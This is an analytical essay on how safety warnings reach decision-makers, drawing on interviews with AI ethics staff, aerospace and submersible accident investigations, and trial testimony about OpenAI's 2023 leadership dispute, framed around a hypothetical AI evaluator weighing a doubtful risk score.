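Advocates who depend on goodwill have to use it carefully. Ayesha, one of Ali's interviewees, said she was supposed to message engineers for help but couldn't do it too often. Ethics staff also tended to work closely with teams that cared about the issue, and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. As a result, the most careful teams may get the most scrutiny. If safety testers did the same, they could end up giving the riskiest project the least attention.

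The relationships are also fragile. Technology companies reorganise often, and James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Suppose a concern depends on four relationships, and each has a 20% chance of ending within a year because someone resigns or moves to another team. The chance that all four last the year is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Losing the sponsor does the most damage, because another friendly engineer can replace an ally but can't approve a delay. The advocate then has to persuade a new manager who made none of the sponsor's promises.

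A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 described stress-related problems, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. Volunteers had trouble presenting the work in their performance reviews, so they could do it well without getting credit. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one who would have to tell a team to cancel its launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he did. Ali and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest for people from marginalised groups, who often feel most obliged to speak up. These studies cannot establish how common such experiences are. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to take part.

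A sponsor can have a more lasting effect by turning a request into a rule than by approving it once. A few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They mostly liked this system. They doubted that a checklist would fix anything by itself, but the system brought in expert reviewers even when nobody on the product team was a friend. Such a rule can also stay in place after the manager who introduced it leaves.

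### Ruth's advantage and her shortage of time

Frontier AI developers already have rules of this kind for severe risks, which is one reason to be careful about applying the technology interviews to them. Testers at OpenAI or Anthropic have a formal procedure for using their results, so they should need less charm to get a hearing. The interviews also date from about 2019 to 2022 and mostly concern unfairness and similar harms at companies where ethics staff had little formal standing. None of the studies in this section examines a decision to release a frontier model.

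They also have a better vocabulary for raising concerns. When ethics staff recommended fairness tools, engineers asked whether they had to reach a score of 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. Ruth, by contrast, can say that the score keeping the model below the High threshold may be invalid, which puts her worry in the decision-maker's terms without turning it into a claim about revenue.

Ruth has only two days. Satterstrom and colleagues watched their team for 31 months, and the fight at Advent was still undecided after five months. Ruth doesn't have time to find allies, win a sponsor and wait for an opening, so she has to rely on relationships she already has. She could ask Daniel to rerun a single task without the cut-off, which might take an hour and would give her a small piece of evidence. If the model solves the task, the two of them can take the result to the chair of the advisory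 group themselves instead of having Ingrid describe it.

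## Accident investigations in aerospace and deep-sea exploration

If Ingrid describes Ruth's finding to the chair, the chair may hear something milder than Ruth meant. Accident investigators have reconstructed many such exchanges, sometimes to the minute, because they can question the people involved and collect their charts, faxes and emails. The best investigators also look beyond the part that broke. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) complained that many investigations stop after finding a technical fault and a person who made a mistake.

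### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber O-rings failed to seal in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against the launch the evening before.

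The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the warning along a chain of reporting. Thiokol reported to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight.

| Time | Who contacted whom | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. | A Marshall manager asked a Thiokol manager, who phoned colleagues in Utah | Whether the forecast cold worried Thiokol |
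| 4 p.m. | Robert Ebeling, in Utah, phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site | The engineers' fears about the O-rings |
| 5:15 p.m. | McDonald couldn't reach Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, so he phoned Marshall's local office, which contacted Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, through his deputy, Judson Lovingood | Arranging a teleconference |
| 5:45 p.m. | Thiokol spoke to Reinartz and Lovingood | Thiokol's opinion that NASA should delay |
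| 6:30 p.m. | Lovingood phoned Reinartz | Lovingood's advice to alert Aldrich |
| 7 p.m. | Reinartz and Mulloy visited Marshall's director, William Lucas, in his motel room | Thiokol's concern, but not Lovingood's advice |
| 8:45 p.m. | Thiokol and Marshall held a second teleconference | Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53°F (12°C) |
| 11 p.m. | Thiokol rejoined the call after a private discussion | A new recommendation to launch |
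| 11:30 p.m. | Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich | Rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings |
| 5 a.m. | Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Lucas | That Thiokol's concern had been resolved |

Thiokol gave its warning because someone at Marshall asked for it, and people on the first teleconference understood it differently. Lovingood believed that Thiokol wanted a delay, while Reinartz thought the company was only raising questions.

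On the second call, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, presented the recommendation. The forecast for launch time was 26°F, far below the coldest previous launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy also challenged it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty.

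During that half hour, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Thiokol's senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening the managers had tried to prove the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't.

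Marshall heard none of this because Thiokol had muted the line. When Thiokol's managers came back with their new recommendation, Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Some of Marshall's own engineers had doubts, but Thiokol now sounded unanimous to them. Asch's experiments suggest that one audible dissenter might have made a difference. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at the launch site, but he was no longer speaking to everyone on the call.

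Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. Lovingood and Lucas could have passed on the warning without him, but respect for the organisation chart kept them from doing so. Lovingood thought Aldrich should know, but he told his boss instead of phoning Aldrich himself. Lucas spoke to both Aldrich and Moore before the launch and didn't mention the warning, explaining later that this was "not the reporting channel".

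In the summer of 1985, Marshall and NASA headquarters bypassed a manager, Aldrich, by discussing the O-rings directly with each other. He told the commission that this was a critical breakdown. If those discussions had gone through his office, he might have asked about the O-rings himself when the forecast turned cold.

### Did the managers know what they were risking?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views and "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. Boisjoly, in *Ethical Decisions*, calls the private discussion an unethical way to make the decision. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

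The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* introduces alongside other views. She argued that managers and engineers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage through their ordinary work. Each time a booster came back damaged, they examined it, found a reason to think the joint still had a safety margin, and flew again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group accepts a departure from what it originally expected, then judges the next departure against that new standard, without anyone having to break a rule or knowingly risk lives.

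Much of the commission's own evidence fits her account. Marshall had stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention. Mulloy had placed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings and then waived it for six flights in a row. Even Boisjoly had accepted some damage. One of the charts he used that night came from an earlier presentation and gave the reasons for continuing to fly.

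The engineers' data were also less clear than they look now. The worst leak of soot past an O-ring had occurred on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, but soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. His colleagues were used to settling such questions with numbers, so by their standard he had lost the argument.

I find Vaughan more convincing on the years before the launch than on the night before it. Lovingood had worked within the same routines as Reinartz and still thought Aldrich needed to know. Lund had too, and he recommended against launching until a customer objected and his boss told him to think like a manager. But even in Lund's case, pressure is hard to separate from persuasion. He testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, which is a reasonable response when a respected engineer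 disagrees.

### Three requests for a photograph

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit to check for damage, but never got the images. The shuttle broke up on its way home 16 days after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

The requests went largely through personal contacts. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, approached Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site. Spaceflight Now explains that Hale had a Top Secret clearance and knew from his time in Mission Control how to ask for military images. Another manager, Lambert Austin, also contacted the military. Rodney Rocha, an engineer on the team assessing the damage, emailed to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA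 Culture, Government Oversight*, nobody answered his email.

According to a NASA presentation on the accident, the requests for images went through different channels, and shuttle managers stopped them all. The refusals confused the engineers and started rumours. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that a senior official at headquarters had turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help, and that Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, had not known of the three requests. Ham did hear that somebody wanted images. She asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for them and found nobody who did, but she didn't ask the engineers assessing the damage.

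According to Centola and Macy's theory, three independent requests should have been persuasive. But they arrived through different people, so no manager could weigh them together, and each could look like one engineer's wish for a better picture.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed "an informal chain of command" that operated outside NASA's rules among the organisational causes of the accident. Informal routes can still be useful to engineers, and Hale's contacts were the quickest way to get a photograph. But because his request had no formal standing, a manager could cancel it without giving the engineers a reason or hearing theirs. NASA later created an independent technical authority to make engineers less dependent on programme managers. A rescue would have been difficult even with images, so nobody can say that a photograph would have saved the crew.

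### Boeing's engineers and its factory

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked colleagues in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the version that was later certified relied on only one.

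The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the main public investigation of what people inside Boeing knew. It found that the company had either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or failed to address them adequately, according to AirInsight (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This disagreement is a reason to give more weight to the emails and documents than to the staff's judgements about motive.

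In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the plane, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that Boeing should stop the production line. The two men met the next month, but the line kept running. Pierson retired soon afterwards. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board.

Pierson easily reached people with authority, but his case does not clearly show that heeding warnings prevents disasters. He was worried about the quality of work in the factory, whereas the official investigations attributed the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS, pilots' lack of information about it and, in the first crash, a sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Pierson believes that factory problems played a part. If he is wrong, stopping the production line might have improved the quality of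 the aeroplanes but left the dangerous software unchanged.

In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had formal reporting channels, but the panel found that employees were confused about them and preferred to take concerns to their own managers. The panel worried that these managers might end up investigating complaints about their own departments. A company can therefore add a reporting channel and still depend on the same personal relationships.

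### A chief executive who heard everything

The submersible Titan imploded on June 18, 2023, on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of its operator, OceanGate. Unlike Moore in 1986, Rush had heard the warnings himself.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected an early version of the vessel and on January 18, 2018 submitted a report listing 26 components that needed attention. The next day he spent two hours arguing for more tests in a meeting with Rush and three other colleagues, including the engineering director. Rush recorded the conversation. Four days later OceanGate dismissed Lochridge, writing in the termination letter that he and Rush were at an "impasse" over the hull, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

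Lochridge then complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that handles retaliation claims. An OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer who had previously been responsible for such cases. The officer received other emails from OSHA and forwarded them to a successor, but never received this one. Nobody at the Coast Guard was expecting it, so nobody noticed it was missing. The OSHA investigator had a large backlog and never began work on the case. OceanGate sued Lochridge, who withdrew the complaint in December 2018 because of the emotional toll and the lack of progress. He never contacted the Coast Guard directly.

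Submersible specialists outside OceanGate were also worried. They discussed the company's plans at a conference in February 2018, and more than 20 of them later signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry practice. Their professional society's rules kept it from sending the letter officially, but Rush received a copy and phoned the person who had started the letter. In April 2019 the owner of another submersible wrote to Rush that noises he had heard on a test dive in Titan suggested a defect in the hull.

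Only one of these warnings clearly changed Rush's plans. In the spring of 2019 the engineering director, Tony Nissen, refused to approve dives to the Titanic, and Rush scheduled more tests. A pilot then found a crack in the hull, and OceanGate took the hull out of service. Rush wanted Nissen's approval, so Nissen's refusal had more force than advice.

Lochridge had described Nissen as hostile to his concerns a year earlier. If the two directors had objected together in January 2018, Rush would have found it harder to treat the matter as a disagreement with one difficult employee. By 2023 OceanGate had no engineering director. The Coast Guard concluded that the company had used firings of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage people from raising concerns. Better go-betweens would not have helped much, because Rush was already hearing the concerns and had the power to act on them.

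### The test that hardly anyone wanted

On a joint mission of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), a warning reached people who could act on it, and they did. The Cassini spacecraft left Earth in 1997 carrying a European probe, Huygens, that would land on Saturn's moon Titan. Huygens could not transmit as far as Earth, so Cassini had to relay its data. Before launch, managers had rejected a full test of this radio link, partly because it would have meant taking equipment apart and recertifying the spacecraft.

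Claudio Sollazzo, who managed ground operations for Huygens in Darmstadt, Germany, was still uneasy about the missing test. In January 1998 he asked a colleague, Boris Smeds, to design an in-flight test, a task outside Smeds's usual work on ground antennas. The plan was to send Cassini a plain radio tone from Earth, but Smeds wanted to include simulated data from the probe, as IEEE Spectrum's *How a Swedish engineer saved a once-in-a-lifetime mission to Titan* (2004) recounts.

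Managers rejected Smeds's test plan. ESA says they considered the tests unnecessary and that he submitted the plan again six months later. Sollazzo and Jean-Pierre Lebreton, the mission's project scientist, backed him, and the managers finally agreed, mainly because the test was easy to do. The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster* says nobody else thought the test was worthwhile. But Sollazzo had asked for a test in the first place, so Smeds probably had more support than that account suggests.

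In February 2000, Smeds used a NASA antenna in California to send a test signal to Cassini, 430 million kilometres away. Each reply took 48 minutes. The tone came back as expected, but the data were scrambled. Making the signal stronger helped at first, then made things worse. That evening, Smeds began to suspect the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency caused by relative motion between sender and receiver. He had only a few hours left on the antenna the next day, so he cut each step of the official test from five minutes to two and used the time he saved to try the signal without the simulated shift, which improved the data.

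The receiver's designers had allowed for the shift in the radio wave's frequency but not in the timing of the data it carried. Huygens would send 8,192 bits per second and approach Cassini at about 5.5 kilometres per second. That speed would change the received data rate by only about 0.15 bits per second, but the receiver could not handle the change. A test with the plain tone that managers had originally approved would not have revealed the problem.

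Some colleagues in Darmstadt thought that Smeds had set up the test wrongly, so he reproduced the fault on an exact copy of the probe on the ground until they believed him. By September he and his allies had persuaded ESA to tell NASA about the fault. ESA convened an independent board, which presented its findings that December. ESA's *Huygens communications link enquiry board report* (2000) found that nobody had written down a requirement to handle the Doppler shift and that no review had recorded a question about it. Mission planners changed Cassini's path to reduce the shift, and Huygens landed successfully in January 2005.

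The fault went unnoticed partly because the Italian company that built the radio treated NASA's laboratory as a competitor and kept the design confidential. NASA could probably have seen the design by signing a non-disclosure agreement, but didn't think it was worth the effort. One of its engineers later said that his team would have spotted the problem immediately.

Smeds had several advantages over Boisjoly. He was asking for a test, so his managers could agree without accepting that anything was wrong. He had two years to persuade them, and nearly five years remained before the landing when he got his result. He could also reproduce the fault for anyone who doubted him. Boisjoly had one evening to persuade his managers, and he could not have proved beyond doubt that he was right unless the shuttle flew.

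### Warnings that leave no report

All these cases were investigated because they ended in accidents. Suppose an organisation receives 100 serious warnings, of which five are correct, and its managers ignore 60 at random. On average, they ignore three correct warnings and 57 mistaken ones. Three disasters follow, and investigators find an ignored warning before each one. The 57 harmless decisions lead to no inquiry. A reader of the three reports would think warnings are nearly always right, although 95% of them were wrong.

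It may still be sensible for managers to act on a warning with a one-in-twenty chance of being correct if a delay takes a week and a disaster kills seven people. But accident reports don't provide that probability, so an executive can't learn from them how often to stop. The success story has the same problem. If Smeds's test had found nothing, no magazine would have written about it, and other engineers have surely fought just as hard for tests that turned out to be unnecessary.

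Hindsight also makes the correct warning stand out from the others. On the morning of Challenger's launch, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the decision-makers had not clearly understood this concern either. During the night, McDonald had raised objections about the O-rings, the ice and the rough seas. Most accounts now concentrate on the O-rings, but a manager choosing among these concerns on January 28 did not know which one people would remember.

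In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out thought the outcome had been more predictable than people who didn't know, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Witnesses have the same difficulty, and some also have reputations to protect. McDonald testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied it. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed, but he said so after a week of testimony about how the shuttle was lost.

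The warnings about Titan also need to be interpreted carefully, because Lochridge and the outside experts were writing about a hull that OceanGate retired in 2019, and its replacement was the one that imploded. Their broader complaint, that the company was skipping the normal tests, applied to both hulls. But the reports can't show that fixing Lochridge's 26 items would have prevented the accident five years later.

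The investigations are much better evidence of where a message went, because the phone records, the faxes and Reinartz's decision not to tell Aldrich would have been the same if Challenger had landed safely.

### Limits that measure the wrong thing

Like these organisations, AI developers have launch dates, confidential designs and a few people who make the final decision. They also use written limits, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold. NASA had called off Challenger's launch on January 27 because of crosswinds, and nobody had to find allies or give up a reputation to stop it. No such limit existed for O-ring temperature. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known of one.

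But a limit only helps if it measures the right thing. During Thiokol's private discussion, McDonald objected that the booster was not qualified to fly below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel would stay warm for hours while the seals around it froze. The booster met the written limit but was still unsafe. Ruth has the same difficulty with the hacking score, because she has to persuade people that the number is wrong before the rule can take effect.

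Ruth's position is easier in some ways. She can rerun her test overnight, as Smeds could with his copy of the probe. A company can often restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, whereas nobody could recall Challenger after launch. The company loses most of that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

Other differences make accidents at AI developers harder to learn from. A shuttle accident is obvious as soon as it happens. A model might help someone carry out a cyberattack months after release, and investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used or whether the attack would have happened anyway. They would then have no obvious date from which to work backwards through the company's messages.

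On the other hand, AI developers release models far more often than NASA launched shuttles, so they can get around the selection problem. Before each release, a company could record every serious objection, along with the objector's estimate of the probability that it is right, and check later how many were. If staff raised 30 doubts like Ruth's, each with a one-in-three chance of being correct, about ten should prove correct. The record would have to include the tests that found nothing, which accident investigators never see.

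## Sworn testimony and internal documents from the struggle over OpenAI's leadership

No frontier AI developer is known to keep such a record. The most detailed evidence of how concerns travel inside one comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. The case went to trial in California in April 2026. Musk's lawyers obtained private messages and questioned under oath the people who had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days.

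*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit in May. The suit was about the company's mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the dismissal. The testimony also needs careful reading. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) explains that Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' statements to attack Altman's credibility, while OpenAI's lawyers tried to make his critics look careless. Messages from the time of the dismissal are better evidence than witnesses' memories two years later.

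### The group that left first

An earlier dispute had split OpenAI's leadership. In 2020 and 2021 a group of senior staff left and founded Anthropic. Seven of its founders came from OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, according to Fortune (2025). Dario Amodei and three other founders, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, had helped write a well-known January 2020 paper on how language models improve with size.

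Personal ties extended to OpenAI's board. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and left it in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year.

Accounts differ on what the group objected to. Some of Dario Amodei's team thought that a 2019 deal had given Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them, according to the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which summarizes the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Hao interviewed about 260 people for the book. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the Microsoft deal was not why they left. He described a disagreement about how to develop and sell the technology,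 and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, though he admitted he didn't know them precisely.

All three accounts could be true. Whoever runs research at an AI company largely decides what it trains, so a dispute about caution can easily become one about who is in charge.

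Hirschman's theory predicts fewer objections after an exit like this, but nobody surveyed OpenAI's staff before and after it. The clearest loss was of two vice-presidents who could act on a colleague's concerns. The group was not simply the cautious side of the company, since Dario Amodei had pushed to train GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, as fast as possible, while arguing that OpenAI shouldn't release it immediately. After 2021, anyone who shared both views had fewer senior allies. Anthropic's founders kept their ties to one another, and in November 2023 OpenAI's directors turned to them within days of dismissing Altman.

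### How concerns about Altman reached the board

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, first complained to Altman himself. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes a document dated September 30, 2022, in which she objected to constant panic and changes of priority. She asked Altman to raise any worries about her work with her directly, because she didn't "want to find out from others".

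Sutskever, who was also a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. He had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his questioning on October 1, 2025, he confirmed that he had waited to act until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

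OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. At the start of 2023 it had nine members, so a majority needed five votes. Three members left during the year, which reduced the majority to four. Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, then had enough votes to form a majority if they voted together.

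Shivon Zilis, one of the three who left, considered Altman a friend but testified that several incidents had made her doubt his candour. By her own account, she had also been a broker. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that after Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or distance herself from OpenAI's other founders, and he chose the first. Zilis testified that she stopped discussing her OpenAI work with him once she joined the board in 2020. People rarely put such a choice in writing or describe it under oath, and a network survey would not have recorded it.

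Murati and Sutskever accused Altman of showing different beliefs to different people, which Burt notes brokers can do. This works only if those people don't tell each other what they heard. Murati testified that she worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said that Altman told him and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman denies being dishonest.

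Murati did compare accounts with a colleague at least once, about a safety review. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to examine risky models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model could skip this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel, and then made sure the model went through the review (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked if she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If her account is right, an informal conversation between colleagues helped keep the model from skipping a formal safety review.

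In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever took his concerns to Toner, whom he had not often dealt with, and then talked to all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

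Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Several other claims did too, and some had passed through more than one person. For example, Sutskever's account of why Altman had left an earlier job came from Murati, who said she had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap, and he didn't speak to Kwon or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. He testified that it hadn't occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He suggested in the memo that the board talk to certain people, but he doesn't know whether anyone did.

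A reader of the memo could therefore easily have counted one witness as several. If two people are each wrong about an incident 20% of the time and judge it independently, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. If the second repeats the first, both will be wrong 20% of the time. The directors had other evidence, including their own dealings with Altman and conversations with Murati, so the memo's weakness doesn't mean that they were mistaken. But Sutskever told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

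### Five days in November

| Date (2023) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, November 16 | Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever sign a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive |
| Friday, November 17 | They tell Altman on a video call, remove Brockman from the board and announce that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them |
| Saturday, November 18 | The directors hold a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over OpenAI (Sutskever thought it might have been Sunday) |
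| Sunday, November 19 | The board repeats that it stands by its decision and replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch |
| Monday, November 20 | Hundreds of employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns, and Sutskever adds his name |
| Tuesday, November 21 | The board agrees to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever give up their seats |

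Before the dismissal, the directors kept staff uninformed so that Altman wouldn't find out. Why they said so little afterwards is harder to explain, but any detailed explanation would probably have exposed Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence and was now running the company. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had influenced its decision. Toner compared her to someone checking the wind before choosing a side, and said that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the dismissal. Each side was waiting for the other to defend the decision to the staff.

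Murati knew more about the board's reasons than almost anyone. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied that they were "very bad" and that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". By then she had tried to rehire him and hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could get the dismissal reversed.

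For a long time, she said something different in public. She denied a press report that she had complained to the board about Altman (Fortune, 2024), but under oath she stood by her criticisms of him.

### Why more than nine in ten employees signed

Murati's name came first on the staff letter. About 500 people had signed by early Monday, and the number passed 700 that day. Field puts the final count at more than 750. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview with Murati, puts it at more than 700 of about 770 employees. More than 90% of the company signed by either count.

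Many employees clearly supported Altman, and hundreds posted hearts or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online. But three signatories of the employee letter had serious doubts about him or about the company's direction, so signing it did not always show confidence in him. Murati and Sutskever had provided the evidence for his dismissal. According to a report carried by Sarkariforms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

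All three said they were trying to save the company. According to CTech, Sutskever testified that if he hadn't changed sides, "the company would be destroyed". Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted. They gave these explanations after the events, and the explanations flatter them, but they fit what the three did at the time better than loyalty to Altman does.

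The fear of collapse also grew as more employees signed the letter. An employee who would prefer a different chief executive has no reason to sign if only 50 people threaten to leave, because OpenAI would survive. Once 600 threaten to leave, the company may not survive, and the same employee may sign to save it without changing their opinion of Altman. As in the threshold models described earlier, a modest majority can then become near-unanimity within a day.

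Microsoft's offer to hire everyone sped this up. The signatories could threaten to resign without risking unemployment, so the board had to take them seriously. In Hirschman's terms, the option of exit strengthened their voice more than it usually does.

Employees' financial motives are harder to separate from their fear that the company would collapse. They were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those shares might have become nearly worthless if the company broke up. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his own stake, which was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. His lawyer wouldn't let him say in his deposition what it had been worth in 2023. Nobody has published a comparison of how many employees with shares to sell signed the employee letter and how many recent recruits without shares did. If both groups signed at the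 same rate, money would look less important.

Peer pressure probably played a part too, since colleagues could see who had signed, and by Monday night anyone who hadn't was in a small minority. Sutskever's signature may have had a particularly strong effect, because employees who privately agreed with the board now saw the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal, asking for its reversal. In Asch's experiments, participants who lost an ally to the majority conformed almost as much as if they had never had one. There doesn't seem to have been an anonymous poll that weekend, which could have shown how much of the support was sincere.

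The board's silence made all of this easier. Employees knew of only one vague reason for the dismissal, but they could see that it was doing a great deal of damage. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". That is secondhand, but if the calls took place, employees were hearing one side of the story from people they knew and almost nothing from the board. Their letter complained about the process of the dismissal, which they could judge, but they had little information about the reasons for it.

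The evidence fits an explanation in which Altman's supporters started the letter, many of the others signed because they feared for the company, and the board gave doubters no reason to refuse. It can't show how many people belonged to each group.

### How the board lost with a majority

The directors still had the votes when they gave in. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and even after Sutskever changed sides, the majority was three to one. No employee or investor could overrule them. But the executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and by Monday the letter made this believable. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner had replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed, and presumably most of the staff did too.

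The directors depended on Sutskever and Murati for their connection to the company. Toner and McCauley came to the office mainly for board meetings, and not always for those. Sutskever and Murati privately passed concerns from inside the company to people with formal power, and this worked well for a few weeks. But information had travelled only from the company to the board. When the board needed someone to explain its decision to 770 people, it had the same two contacts, and both of them signed the letter.

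Altman's supporters had a much denser network of colleagues who talked to one another all weekend. According to Centola and Macy's theory, risky acts such as threatening to resign spread more easily through this kind of network because everyone hears the same appeal from several people. The board would have needed what they call a wide bridge, such as ten or twenty respected managers who knew the evidence and were willing to defend it. Telling that many people in advance would almost certainly have alerted Altman and made the dismissal impossible, but because the board kept its plan secret, nobody was ready to support it.

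Sutskever also misjudged his colleagues, whom he hadn't expected "to feel strongly either way". He had spent a year watching the balance of friendships among nine directors but apparently gave little thought to friendships among the staff.

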